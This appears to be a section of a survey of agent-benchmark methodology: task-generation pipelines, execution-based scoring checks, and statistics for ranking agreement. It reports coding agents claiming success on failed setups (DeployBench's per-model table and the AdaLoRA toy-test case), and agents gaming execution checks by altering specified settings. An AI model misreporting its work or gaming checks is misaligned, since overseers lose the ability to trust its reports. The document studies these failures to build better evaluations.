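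SetUpAgent succeeded with only 22% of the 2,377 repositories, so the tasks come disproportionately from software that is easy to install. The researchers inspected five failures from SWA-Bench, all of which had errors while building the software. In four, the installation instructions were at least two links away, and in three, the only documented way to run the tests used Docker containers, which SetUpAgent does not support. *SUPER*'s Expert set has a similar bias.

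*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 11 programming languages. The model fills in human-checked environment templates instead of working out every command from the documentation. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this method produced working environments for about 2.4 times as many as SetUpAgent did.

Wang and colleagues' pipeline runs the tests on three versions of the code. "Base" is the code before the pull request, "before" adds only the developer's new tests, and "after" adds the developer's solution too. For a bug fix, some tests must fail in "before" and pass in "after". For a feature request, the new tests may call a function that doesn't exist yet, so the "before" version can't be built. Earlier pipelines discarded such cases as errors. Wang and colleagues treat the failed build as evidence that the feature was missing, and use the new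 tests that pass in "after". This lets them include many more feature requests, but a failed build is weaker evidence that the tests are any good, because every test fails when the code can't be built, including one that checks nothing.

The pipeline started with 137,048 pull requests that had passed filters for activity, popularity and size. Of these, 28,513 (21%) yielded a working environment with readable test results. The rate was 41% for Python and Go but about 10% for C, C++ and C#. The pipeline then built each environment three times and ran the developer's solution three times, dropping tasks whose results varied. After further checks by language models, 11,133 tasks from 3,971 repositories remained. Processing took about 67 minutes per task, mostly for building and testing the software.

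Repeated runs filter out unreliable tests, but not tests that are unfair to someone who has only read the issue. For example, a test may call a method by a name that appears only in the developer's code. The developer's solution then passes every run, but an equally good solution that uses another name fails. The pipeline therefore has a language model compare each issue with its tests. If the tests depend on names the issue doesn't state, the pipeline adds those names to the task as hints. It rejects tasks with worse mismatches.

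These language-model reviewers are unreliable in different ways. In a comparison with human labels, GPT-5 missed 63% of the problematic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 8% but had a false positive rate of 62%, twice the human reviewers' 31%. To supplement the model reviewers, Wang and colleagues recruited 82 people to check tasks that the strongest models had failed.

Checking failed tasks protects agents from unfair rejections, but it doesn't find tasks that agents pass too easily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that where developers wrote few tests, an agent can pass with a change that a human reviewer would reject. They also cite an analysis of SWE-bench which found that for 32.67% of successful solutions, the issue's text or comments contained the correct code or pointed directly to it. The agent may only have to copy the answer in such a task, even if the environment, solution and tests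 all work.

### Questions whose answers the pipeline computes

The recordings and pull requests contain work that people did for their own reasons. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used agents to invent data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, and to compute the answers. Experts contribute only indirectly, through 100 questions from an existing benchmark in each field and through published papers, from which the agent extracts typical analysis steps.

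Each task begins as a "concept", which specifies a scientific domain, a type of data and the operations a solver should have to perform. The agent then writes a "recipe", a plan for one specific question. The recipe covers where the data come from, how to compute and verify the answer, and what to leave out of the question to avoid revealing the method. The agent then follows the recipe to produce the question, data files and a reference answer, which it computes by running code.

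The same model then tries to solve the task three times without seeing the answer. A judge reads the attempts and rates the task's verifiability (whether the question and data determine a single answer) and difficulty (how often the solver found that answer). A task is "hard" if no valid attempt matched the reference answer. If a task is not both hard and verifiable, the agent revises the recipe. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, it changes the concept. The process stops after at most ten rounds.

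One revision shows how this can make a task more realistic. Researchers can attach short tags to DNA molecules before copying them for sequencing, then count the distinct tags to find how many molecules there were originally. In the first version of the task, a solver only had to count the distinct tags in the file. The revised version added sequencing errors, so the same tag could appear with several slightly different spellings. In all three attempts, the solver counted each spelling as a separate molecule and got the wrong answer.

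After finishing with a task, the agent also writes notes on which designs were too easy or ambiguous, and it consults them when proposing new concepts. In a materials science test, using these notes reduced the solver's success rate from 66.7% to 35.0%.

Selecting tasks that the solver fails also selects tasks with wrong reference answers, because a wrong reference answer makes the solver fail too. In an invented example, 5 of 100 drafts have wrong answers, the judge catches 3 of them, and 10 of the 95 correct drafts are too hard for the solver. The pipeline then labels 12 tasks as hard, and 2 of them (17%) have wrong answers, compared with 5% of the original drafts. Any pipeline that selects tasks this way will increase the share of wrong answers unless the judge catches nearly all of them.

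Results from later models give a rough upper limit on how many of the reference answers are wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the models that generated the tasks, scored 96% on the computational biology tasks generated by GPT-5.6 Sol. Few of the reference answers for those tasks can be wrong, unless both models made the same mistakes. The best score on the computational biology tasks generated by Claude Opus 4.8 was 81%. The remaining 19% could be due to wrong reference answers, hard tasks or both.

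Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of the generated and human-made benchmarks. The generated tasks got higher average ratings in all three fields, although the judges rated the human-made materials science questions as more verifiable. These ratings are weak evidence of correctness because the judges are the same models that generated the tasks, and they saw the questions and data files but not the reference answers.

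Generation is also expensive. A question cost $22 to $58 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly for writing the tasks and solving each one repeatedly. Fifty computational biology questions from GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $5,600, not much less than the $6,580 that *SUPER* paid experts for fifty solutions, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

### Starting from the sequence of tool calls

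In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) chose the solution before writing the task. They extended τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In τ²-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, using tools to look up and change database records. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the same state as the gold sequence of tool calls would.

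Benchmark authors usually write a scenario first and then work out which tool calls it needs. This tends to produce the same combinations of tools repeatedly. The TASTE pipeline searches for varied sequences of tools first, then has a language model write a scenario for each.

Most random sequences make no sense, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. TASTE therefore learns which tools can plausibly follow each other. It proposes a sequence, a language model judges whether a realistic request could lead to it, and TASTE updates two tables of counts. For each pair of preceding tools $c$ and next tool $t$, $C^+(c,t)$ counts appearances in plausible sequences and $C^-(c,t)$ counts appearances that the judge marked as a problem. With the settings the researchers used, the probability of choosing $t$ next simplifies to

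$$P(t\mid c)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{C^{+}(c,t)+0.1}{C^{-}(c,t)+0.1}\right)^{T}$$

Adding 0.1 to each count means that TASTE can still choose tools with no counts, and the exponent $T$ falls from 3 towards 1 during training. Suppose that, after a certain pair of calls, sending a voucher has 6 plausible appearances and 1 implausible one, while changing the reservation has 0 plausible appearances and 8 implausible ones. With $T=1$, the weights are $6.1/1.1\approx5.5$ and $0.1/8.1\approx0.012$, so TASTE is about 450 times as likely to choose the voucher. For the airline, training raised the share of acceptable sequences to 86.7%, compared with 6.7% when tools were chosen at random.

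TASTE then generates 2,000 sequences for each business, groups similar ones and takes a central example from each group. This gave 278 sequences in total. When measuring similarity, it treats swapping one kind of flight search for another as a smaller difference than swapping a search for a cancellation.

For each sequence, a language model invents a customer, a request and the necessary database records. A program checks that the gold calls run. A verifier agent then attempts the task, with the gold calls as hints, shuffled and with some details removed. If it succeeds, TASTE makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vague or adding a fully booked flight on the right route, and checks the new version too. AutoSciBench looks for tasks that its solver fails. Because TASTE requires its verifier to succeed with help, it is easier to tell a hard task from an impossible one.

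Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on 136 tasks from the original benchmark, 17 of which other researchers had found to be invalid. It rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail tasks. Of the tasks it accepted, 100% of the airline tasks and 97% of the retail tasks were valid. Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, but this depends on what share of the tasks tested are invalid. The reported rates imply that the verifier accepted about 2 of the 17 invalid tasks. At those rates, if half of the newly generated drafts were invalid, about 13% of the drafts it accepted would be invalid too.

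The researchers also examined the 15 finished tasks that no tested agent had solved, which were the most suspicious, and found all of them valid. This doesn't show how many of the other tasks have faults that only some agents run into.

One such fault would be a request with more than one acceptable outcome. If a customer would accept either a refund or a voucher but the gold sequence issues a voucher, an agent that gives a refund fails. The verifier may not detect this, because its hints point to the voucher.

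Keren and colleagues spent $725 generating the whole set, or about $2.60 per task. The cost was low because people had already built the tools, company rules and database for τ²-bench, as well as example tasks for TASTE to start from. The researchers also compiled a list of ways a customer can mislead an agent. A team without an environment like τ²-bench would have to build one first.

### Testing the tests against other solutions

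Tests that accept a single reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with SessionFarmer, a pipeline that builds tasks from logs of developers working with coding agents. In the public set of 242 tasks, 57.9% of the original code changes included no changes to test files, so a language model has to write the tests.

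The pipeline then refines the tests in two ways. First, it creates "mutants", versions of the solution that each break one requirement, which the tests should reject. In the web log example, a mutant might run every step but read only the first thousand lines. TerminalWorld's partial trial only removes steps, so it might not expose a test too weak to catch this mutant. Second, a "blind" solver writes its own solution. If the tests reject that solution, they may be too closely tied to the original code. This refinement raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected, by 7 to 9 percentage points.

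SessionFarmer also reduces the risk of copying mistakes from the reference solution into the task. It takes the requirements from what the developer asked for or approved in the conversation, and uses the finished code only to confirm which of them were completed. For a second set of tasks, built from a company's private logs, the developers who had written the original code, and so knew what they wanted it to do, reviewed the results. They endorsed more than 94% of the task boundaries, task descriptions and code-quality criteria they checked, but that figure does not cover the tests. If the tests and the blind solver's code were based on the same misreading of a requirement, they would agree, and running more solutions of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

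## Scoring by whether the code ran

*SUPER* scores its Auto tasks by whether the agent's code ran, because they have neither gold answers nor tests. This check takes almost no effort to apply, but it passes some failed attempts and fails some good ones. Whether it still ranks agents correctly depends mostly on whether it makes these mistakes equally often for every agent.

### The Script-Executed rule

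Each Auto task names a script, such as run_prompt_selection.py. Under the Script-Executed rule, an agent succeeds if it runs that script, the printed output shows no exception (an error that normally stops a Python program), and the script runs for at least ten seconds.

The minimum run time catches failures that raise no exception. A script that lacks a required argument, for instance, may print a message and stop at once. *SUPER* set the threshold at ten seconds because, in the experts' solutions, that was a good compromise for telling successful runs from short unsuccessful ones. A higher threshold would reject more correct runs of very small experiments, and a lower one would accept more scripts that load their packages, hit a problem and quit.

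Nothing else about the run affects the score. An agent passes as long as the script keeps running, even if it started the script with a different dataset or model from the one in the task, or gave a wrong number in its final answer.

### Agreement with landmarks and accuracy

The team tested the rule on attempts by one agent, ReAct-SUPER, on the Masked set, whose sub-problems can also be scored with landmarks and gold answers. They counted a landmark score above one half as a success. Script-Executed agreed with the landmarks in 90% of cases and with accuracy in 69%.

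The team describes two kinds of disagreement between Script-Executed and landmarks. Sometimes the script produced the correct answer but raised an exception at the end, for example while drawing a figure, so Script-Executed counted a failure. In other cases the script ran for ten seconds and counted as a success, but failed much later because of a wrong setting or an exception, and never reached the answer. Taken literally, the rule should have caught those late exceptions, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't.

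The high agreement with landmarks is not very surprising, because a landmark also shows only that code ran. A training run with the wrong settings can satisfy both measures, and only its accuracy reveals the mistake. This probably explains much of the drop from 90% to 69%.

Script-Executed's 69% agreement with accuracy may also be only 11 points better than that of a check that failed every attempt. ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 41.6% on the Masked set, so if the team used those attempts, such a check would have agreed with accuracy about 58% of the time.

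Most of the disagreements with accuracy were probably failed attempts that the rule passed, since the same agent's average landmark score was 72.5%, far above its accuracy. If all of them were, the rule passed 31 of every 58 wrong attempts, or 53%. (This treats accuracy as all or nothing, although an answer can be partly right.)

The rule must pass a smaller share of failures on the Auto set than on the Masked set. If it passed half of them, every agent would have scored about 50% or more, but every agent tested in 2024 passed fewer than 20% of the Auto tasks. This is plausible because much of the setup in a Masked sub-problem is complete before the agent begins, so the script may start even if the agent does something wrong, whereas in an Auto task the agent has to install everything first. The 90% and 69% figures therefore don't measure how often the rule is wrong on Auto tasks.

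The agreement rates also come from a single agent, ReAct-SUPER, so they can't show whether the rule is equally lenient with other agents. One agent might fail mostly by giving up during installation, which the rule would catch, while another might fail mostly by starting the script with invented settings, which it would miss.

### Weaker and stronger checks

Other researchers face the same problem in benchmarks where the agent's whole job is to set up a repository so that its code runs. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for deploying software, lists several of these and the checks they use, from searching for missing packages to running commands and tests. The main kinds of check are, from weak to strong:

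| Check | What a pass means | Example of a failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static import check | An analysis program finds an installed package for every import in the code, without running the code | A package is installed but crashes when used |
| Test collection | The testing tool can load the repository's test files, without running the tests | A test would fail as soon as it ran |
| Exit code | A chosen command finishes without reporting an error | The command did too little, or the wrong thing |
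| Tests passing | Some or all of the repository's own tests succeed | The main program needs a component that the tests replace with a stand-in |
| Running the paper's experiment | A short version of the experiment runs and leaves the expected outputs | The outputs contain wrong numbers |

The order is approximate, because a check's strength depends on both what runs and what the check tests afterwards. An exit code of 0 means little after an installation command and much more after a training run. Script-Executed requires the experiment itself to run, as the strongest check does, but tests only for exceptions and running time.

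*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) applies the static import check to 329 Python repositories. A program called pyright reports every import for which it can't find an installed package. The team chose this check because it is light enough to use on hundreds of repositories, but they acknowledge that it can miss problems that appear only when the code runs.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a problem. Sapiens, a repository from Facebook's research group, depends on a package called mmcv, which can appear to be installed and import without error even when a compiled component needed for training is missing. Two agents each spent more than ten minutes on Sapiens and built environments of over 11 gigabytes. The deep-learning software in both environments could access the GPU, but training stopped immediately because the component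 was missing.

ResearchEnvBench has 44 such repositories. Wang and colleagues tested four agents on them with checks ranging from missing imports to training on several GPUs. Depending on the agent, the GPU was accessible in 80% to 93% of the finished environments, but the repository's own program ran on a GPU in only 42% to 49%.

In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar drop with their own setup agent, which runs on GPT-5. They distinguish three levels: the software installs, its tests run, and its main program runs. An environment reaches a level when at least one command of that kind finishes with exit code 0. Of 122 Python repositories, 110 reached the testing level and 55 reached the running level. The drop was smaller on two other collections, from 34 to 25 of 40 repositories and from 41 to 33 of 50. The testing level is easy to reach, since a command that prints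 the software's version number can be enough. Some of the drop may also come from libraries that have no main program to run.

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual signs of success with a more thorough inspection by two language-model agents. A "prosecutor" examines the finished environment, imports the main packages, tries commands from the README, runs the tests and lists any faults as charges. A "judge" checks each charge with one or two commands of its own, and dismisses it if the fault concerns an optional package or has an external cause. The environment passes if the judge upholds none of the charges.

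EnvBench's setup method built environments for 100 Python repositories, of which 90% passed the static import check and 38% passed the inspection. Across three specialised setup tools, counting signs such as a completed build or an exit code of 0 as success gave pass rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the inspection did.

The inspection has no gold answer to check against, though, and its instructions tell the prosecutor to bring a charge when in doubt, so some of the gap may come from excessive strictness. The 90% is also hard to reconcile with *EnvBench*, where even experts' setup scripts passed the static check on only two thirds of a sample of repositories. The two teams may have counted passes differently.

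*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison because it put every attempt through a weak check and then, if the attempt passed, a strong one. In each of its 51 tasks, the agent gets a paper, its code and an empty virtual machine, and has to prepare the machine to run one of the paper's experiments. A program that the agent never sees then runs a short version of the experiment. It first searches the log for common errors such as missing packages, failed compilation and crashes. If it finds none, it checks for the outputs that experiment should produce.

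Five models made 255 attempts, of which 74 succeeded and 181 failed. The search for common errors caught only 82 of the failures, and the second check caught the other 99. Without the second check, the average success rate would have been 68% instead of 29%.

| Test | Weaker check | Passed | Stronger check | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, EnvBench's method on 100 repositories | No missing imports | 90% | Inspection by two agents | 38% |
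| Li and colleagues, 122 repositories | A test command works | 90% | The main program runs | 45% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResearchEnvBench, four agents | GPU accessible | 80–93% | Program runs on a GPU | 42–49% |
| Wang and colleagues, DeployBench, five models | No common error in the log | 68% | Expected outputs present | 29% |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the percentages are probably out of date.

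In one DeployBench task, an agent ran code successfully but still failed. The task uses a paper that introduces AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models efficiently. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own package, wrote a test with a toy model, which passed, and reported success. The hidden program then used the paper's script to try to fine-tune a real language model on 64 examples for three steps, but stopped because it lacked another package that the toy test hadn't needed.

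Weak checks also fail environments that work. In *EnvBench*, Eliseeva and colleagues had experts write setup scripts for 30 of the Python repositories, and only 66.7% of the scripts passed the static import check. Some of the repositories may be impossible to set up. Other scripts probably failed because code often imports optional packages, for example to support a rarely used file format, and the static check counts these as missing even though the program runs without them.

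### When an imperfect check keeps the order

A check can inflate every score and still rank agents correctly. Let $p$ be an agent's true success rate, $s$ the share of its successes that the check passes, and $f$ the share of its failures that the check passes. A perfect check has $s=1$ and $f=0$. The observed success rate $q$ is made up of the successes that pass and the failures that pass:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

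Suppose the check passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and agent A actually solves 40 of 100 tasks. The check passes 36 of A's 40 successes and 12 of its 60 failures, for an observed rate of 48%. If agent B solves 35 tasks, the check passes 31.5 of its successes and 13 of its failures on average, for a rate of 44.5%. A is still ahead, but its lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.5.

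If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both agents, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$q_A-q_B=(s-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

The ranking is therefore correct whenever $s$ is greater than $f$, meaning the check passes a larger share of successes than of failures. Every gap between agents then shrinks to $s-f$ times its true size. If $s$ equals $f$, all agents get the same score, and if $s$ is smaller than $f$, the ranking reverses.

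DeployBench's search for common errors has an $s$ of 1, because an attempt must pass it to count as a success, and an $f$ of 99/181, or about 0.55. If both values were the same for every agent, a true lead of 10 points would show up as 4.5 points. The agents would stay in the same order, but the smaller lead would take more tasks to detect.

This condition is weaker than Zhu and colleagues' outcome validity, which requires $s=1$ and $f=0$. Many benchmarks fall short of outcome validity, including ones with much more elaborate scoring than an execution check. Zhu and colleagues found such flaws in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed. One was KernelBench, where models write code for GPUs. Its tests compared the code's output with a correct version's on random inputs, but the inputs varied too little, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct code by 31 percentage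 points.

Seven of the ten also had flaws in task validity, the match between solving a task and having the ability it is meant to test. The formula doesn't cover these flaws because it describes only how well the observed rate reflects success on the tasks. An agent may succeed through a shortcut in the task or fail because the task is impossible. Any pass on an impossible task does add to $f$, since every attempt at it is actually a failure.

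### When agents fail in different ways

An agent's value of $f$ depends on the kinds of failures it has. Suppose agent A tends to stop when it can't install a package. The script never starts, so the check catches nearly all of its failures and $f$ is 0.05. Agent B tends to get the script running by changing whatever stands in the way, including settings the task specified, so its $f$ is 0.20. The check passes 90% of successes for both:

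- A truly solves 40% of the tasks, and its observed rate is $0.05+0.85\times0.40=0.39$, or 39%.
- B truly solves 35%, and its observed rate is $0.20+0.70\times0.35=0.445$, or 44.5%.

B now appears to lead by 5.5 points, although A is really 5 points better. Adding tasks would make the estimate of B's apparent lead more precise but wouldn't correct the order. A smaller difference in $f$ would also reverse the order. If A's $f$ is 5%, B appears to lead once its $f$ exceeds about 11.5%.

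If the better agent has the higher $f$, the ranking stays the same, because the extra passes go to the agent that is already ahead. This may be common, because agents that handle installation well fail mostly in later steps, where an execution check is more likely to miss the failure. The ranking is most likely to change when two agents have similar ability but one is more cautious.

ResearchEnvBench contains a reversal like this. Wang and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.1-Codex, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The repository's program ran on a GPU for 19 of 43 repositories with Codex and 18 with Claude Code. On the weaker check of whether the GPU was accessible, Claude Code passed for 41 of 44 repositories and Codex for 35. When the program failed to run on a GPU, the GPU was still accessible about nine times in ten with Claude Code and about two times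 in three with Codex. The agents differed by only one repository on the stricter check, so they may be equally good, but Claude Code would have seemed clearly better on the weaker check alone.

DeployBench offers a test with larger differences. Agents had to write a short report at the end of each task, stating whether the setup had succeeded. An agent's own report is a poor check, but it often rests on something the agent ran, like the toy test for AdaLoRA. Wang and colleagues list, for each model, how many failed attempts the agent ended by itself while reporting success. Adding these to the real successes gives the scores that the models would have received if the benchmark had believed them:

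| Model | Failed attempts reported as successes | True success rate | Success rate if believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 25 (48%) | 51% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 27 (19%) | 47% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 of 37 (41%) | 27% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 17 of 47 (36%) | 8% | 41% |

The last column assumes that agents also reported their real successes as successes, which was untrue in at least one case. Eight of the ten pairs of models keep their order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses its 20-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro and ties with it, and GPT-5.4 Mini overtakes Grok 4.20. All five models ran the same tasks in the same scaffold, OpenHands, so the share of failures counted as passes can more than double from one model to another even when the setup is the same.

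These values of $f$ apply to self-reports. If a separate program checked execution, $f$ would probably vary less between agents because it wouldn't depend on how candid they are, but it would still depend on how far their failed attempts got. Measuring this variation would require comparing the program's results with gold answers separately for each agent, which *SUPER* did for only one.

Developers can also cause a difference by tuning a setup tool to the check. The setup agent SetupX, which shares its name with the paper, looks up advice in a database that Zhou and colleagues compiled from earlier attempts. Where available, verdicts from the prosecutor and judge helped decide what went into the database, and the same kind of prosecutor and judge then scored the final test. Zhou and colleagues removed all entries about the test repositories. The database raised SetupX's pass rate from 82%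 to 92%, while Claude Code reached 73%. The extra ten points may all come from better environments, but some could come from environments better suited to passing this particular check.

### Hidden checks, output checks and human review

An agent that knows how an execution check works can satisfy it without doing the task, as *SUPER* acknowledges. Training an agent on the Auto tasks may teach it to do this. There are three main defences, which also help against honest mistakes.

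In both DeployBench and ResearchEnvBench, a program the agent has never seen tests the environment after the agent finishes. The program reruns the code itself, so nothing the agent printed counts as evidence. Script-Executed instead relies on output from the agent's own session, and the task tells the agent which script matters. A benchmark builder could keep the task as it is and rerun the script afterwards in the finished environment, which would take some extra computing time.

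For AdaLoRA, the hidden program checks that its own run produced new files, including one that the software writes only when the central part of the paper's method is active. A run with that part switched off would fail this check even if it printed no error. The check doesn't compare any result with a gold answer, so it could still miss a wrong learning rate.

Output checks like this are difficult to add to generated tasks. For DeployBench, Wang and colleagues got each experiment to work themselves and then wrote its check by hand, which they say is why the benchmark has only 51 tasks. A language model could guess from the code which files a script should produce, but no one can confirm the guess without running the script successfully, and a check based on a wrong guess would fail every correct attempt.

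Reviewers can read a random sample of attempts and judge whether each one did what the task asked. When scores are used to rank agents, reviewers should sample each agent separately. In the example with agents A and B, about 8% of A's passes are actually failures, compared with 29% of B's. Reviewers who read 50 passes from each agent would expect to find about 4 false passes for A and 15 for B, enough to show that the two scores aren't comparable. They should also read some attempts that the check failed, to catch cases like the script that produced the right answer and then crashed while drawing a figure. With enough attempts scored against gold answers, researchers can also correct the scores.

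## Testing whether two sets give the same ranking: SUPER's figures worked through

In 2024, *SUPER* described the ranking of agents on its Auto set as "mostly consistent" with the ranking on its Masked set, but reported no coefficient. The published scores are enough to calculate one, although they cover too few systems for a firm answer.

### The procedure

A full comparison has five steps:

1. Choose systems that span the range of ability for which people will use the ranking.
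2. Run every system on both task sets, with the same limits on time and tokens.
3. Compute ranking agreement, usually as Kendall's tau.
4. Resample the tasks and the systems many times to see how much tau could have varied by chance.
5. Split the curated set into random halves and measure how well they agree with each other. If two halves of the same set disagree, a generated set will disagree with it too.

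### Choosing the systems and the reference

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied how much the first step matters. They compared dozens of benchmarks using the scores of more than 200 models, and released their method as a software package, BenchBench. When they used only a few models, tau depended heavily on which ones they picked, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. Tau between LMArena and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. They treat five shared models as the minimum for a comparison and recommend at least ten, sampled at random from the whole range available.

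Tau also depends on how widely the models differ in ability. Nearly any benchmark ranks a very strong model above a very weak one, so a wide range of models produces a high tau. Perlitz and colleagues found that tau was lower for models ranked next to each other, and that benchmarks almost never gave the same top three. They therefore recommend reporting tau for groups of neighbouring models as well as for the full range.

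*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. It compares human rankings of summarization systems with rankings by ROUGE, a score based on the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Tau was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another over all pairs of systems, but only 0.08 and 0 over pairs within half a ROUGE point of each other. Papers report an average improvement of half a point for a new system, so ROUGE was nearly useless for the comparisons researchers most often made with it.

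Choosing a different reference can also change the result. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with LMArena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although the two references are supposed to measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several references into one ranking. Following this and their other recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Builders of agent benchmarks can seldom average references this way, because few tasks of any one kind have expert solutions. *SUPER* has two curated sets, but both come from the same 45 notebooks.

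There is also no fixed value above which agreement counts as high. Perlitz and colleagues suggest comparing a new benchmark's tau with the values that other benchmarks reach against the same reference. As a rough baseline, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out the likely reason, which is that two evaluations may agree simply because both track general capability. A generated set should therefore agree with its curated counterpart clearly better than an unrelated benchmark does.

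### Resampling tasks and systems

The bootstrap is the usual way to put a confidence interval on tau. A program draws 250 tasks at random, with replacement, from a set of 250, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the scores, the rankings and tau. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the tau values form the interval.

Systems need resampling too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested this on three collections of summaries. They split the systems and documents into two groups, calculated a 95% interval from one group, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other, as it should 95% of the time. It did so 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the documents, 76% to 81% when they resampled only the systems, and 82% to 98% when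 they resampled both. An interval that treats the systems as fixed therefore applies to those systems and may be far too narrow for others.

In that study, both rankings came from the same documents, whereas two task sets share no tasks. The program should therefore draw tasks from each set separately but use the same draw of systems for both. For a set like Masked, it should draw whole notebooks, because sub-problems from the same notebook are not independent.

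Intervals on tau tend to be wide. *RankShift* (2026), a study of benchmarks for converting documents into structured text, resampled its 16 models and got an interval of 0.28 to 0.65 around an average tau of 0.475. *RehearsalBench* reported a Spearman correlation of 0.92, and its interval was also wide, from 0.50 to 0.92. That interval reflects only the choice of real changes, since the models and benchmark scores stayed fixed. The estimate is at the top of the interval because resampling adds noise, which seldom raises a correlation already near its maximum. Leaving out two changes, both at US banks, lowered the correlation to 0.73.

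Researchers can also test whether two rankings agree more than random ones would. *RehearsalBench* reports a p-value of 0.0002 from shuffling one set of scores 10,000 times. A low p-value shows that the rankings are related, which hardly anyone would doubt for two sets of coding tasks, but not that they agree well enough for one set to replace the other.

### What the curated set can agree with

A curated set of 45 tasks produces a noisy ranking, and noise limits how well any other set can agree with it. To estimate this limit, researchers split the set into two random halves, rank the systems on each half and calculate the agreement, then average the result over many splits. Call this average $r$. It is too low for the full set, because each half has only half the tasks. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full set, meaning the agreement expected between two sets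 of its size:

$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The generated set has a reliability of its own. If both sets measure the same thing, and $R_C$ and $R_G$ are the reliabilities of the curated and generated sets, the highest agreement to expect between them is

$$\sqrt{R_C\,R_G}$$

Suppose the halves of a curated set agree at 0.6. The full set's reliability is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If a generated set has a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling on agreement between the two sets is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.9}=0.82$. An observed agreement of 0.78 would be close to that ceiling, but if the ceiling were 0.95, it would point to a real difference between the sets.

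Dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise, so *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which uses this ceiling to compare the internal structure of language models, advises reporting the raw agreement alongside any corrected value. The formulas are also only approximate for rank correlations (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, 2026).

A generated set's correlation with half of a curated set can exceed the half-to-half figure. The survey study ranked questions by how much answers differed between groups of people. For ideological groups, the rankings from two halves of the respondents correlated at 0.35, but one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. This is possible because the predictions have no sampling noise. A generated set with hundreds of tasks would have less sampling noise than half of a small curated set, so it could agree with one half better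 than the other half does.

Another approach is to compare sets of equal size. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds test questions about a given subject in more than 20 benchmark suites. The study ranked eight models on the questions the tool found and on an equal number from a test made specifically for that subject. As a control, it compared the rankings from two random samples of that size, both drawn from the specific test. These two rankings agreed fairly well for most subjects, but the ranking from the search results often agreed much less with the specific test's, with tau sometimes near zero or negative. Small samples could not explain this difference, because the control used samples of the same size. On questions about Hinduism, for example, models that led on a multiple-choice test could come nearly last when they had to complete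 sentences.

Even rankings based on human judgments don't agree perfectly with each other. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) compared rankings from random samples of 100 documents whose summaries people had scored, and tau reached only about 0.8 to 0.85. An automatic score with a tau of 0.8 would therefore have been about as good as a second round of human judging.

### Five systems on SUPER's sets

The *SUPER* team ran six systems on 250 of the 604 Auto tasks. Five of these also have scores on the Masked and Expert sets, in percent:

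| System | Auto | Masked accuracy | Expert accuracy | Expert landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o | 18.8 | 41.6 | 14.4 | 42.6 |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o | 18.0 | 46.1 | 16.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o mini | 14.8 | 31.5 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 14.0 | 37.0 | 12.2 | 33.6 |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 27.0 | 3.3 | 16.1 |

Five systems make ten pairs. Eight of the pairs have the same order on Auto and Masked. The order is reversed for the first two systems in the table and for the third and fourth, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The Spearman correlation is 0.8, almost the same as Epoch AI's median for two benchmarks in the same category.

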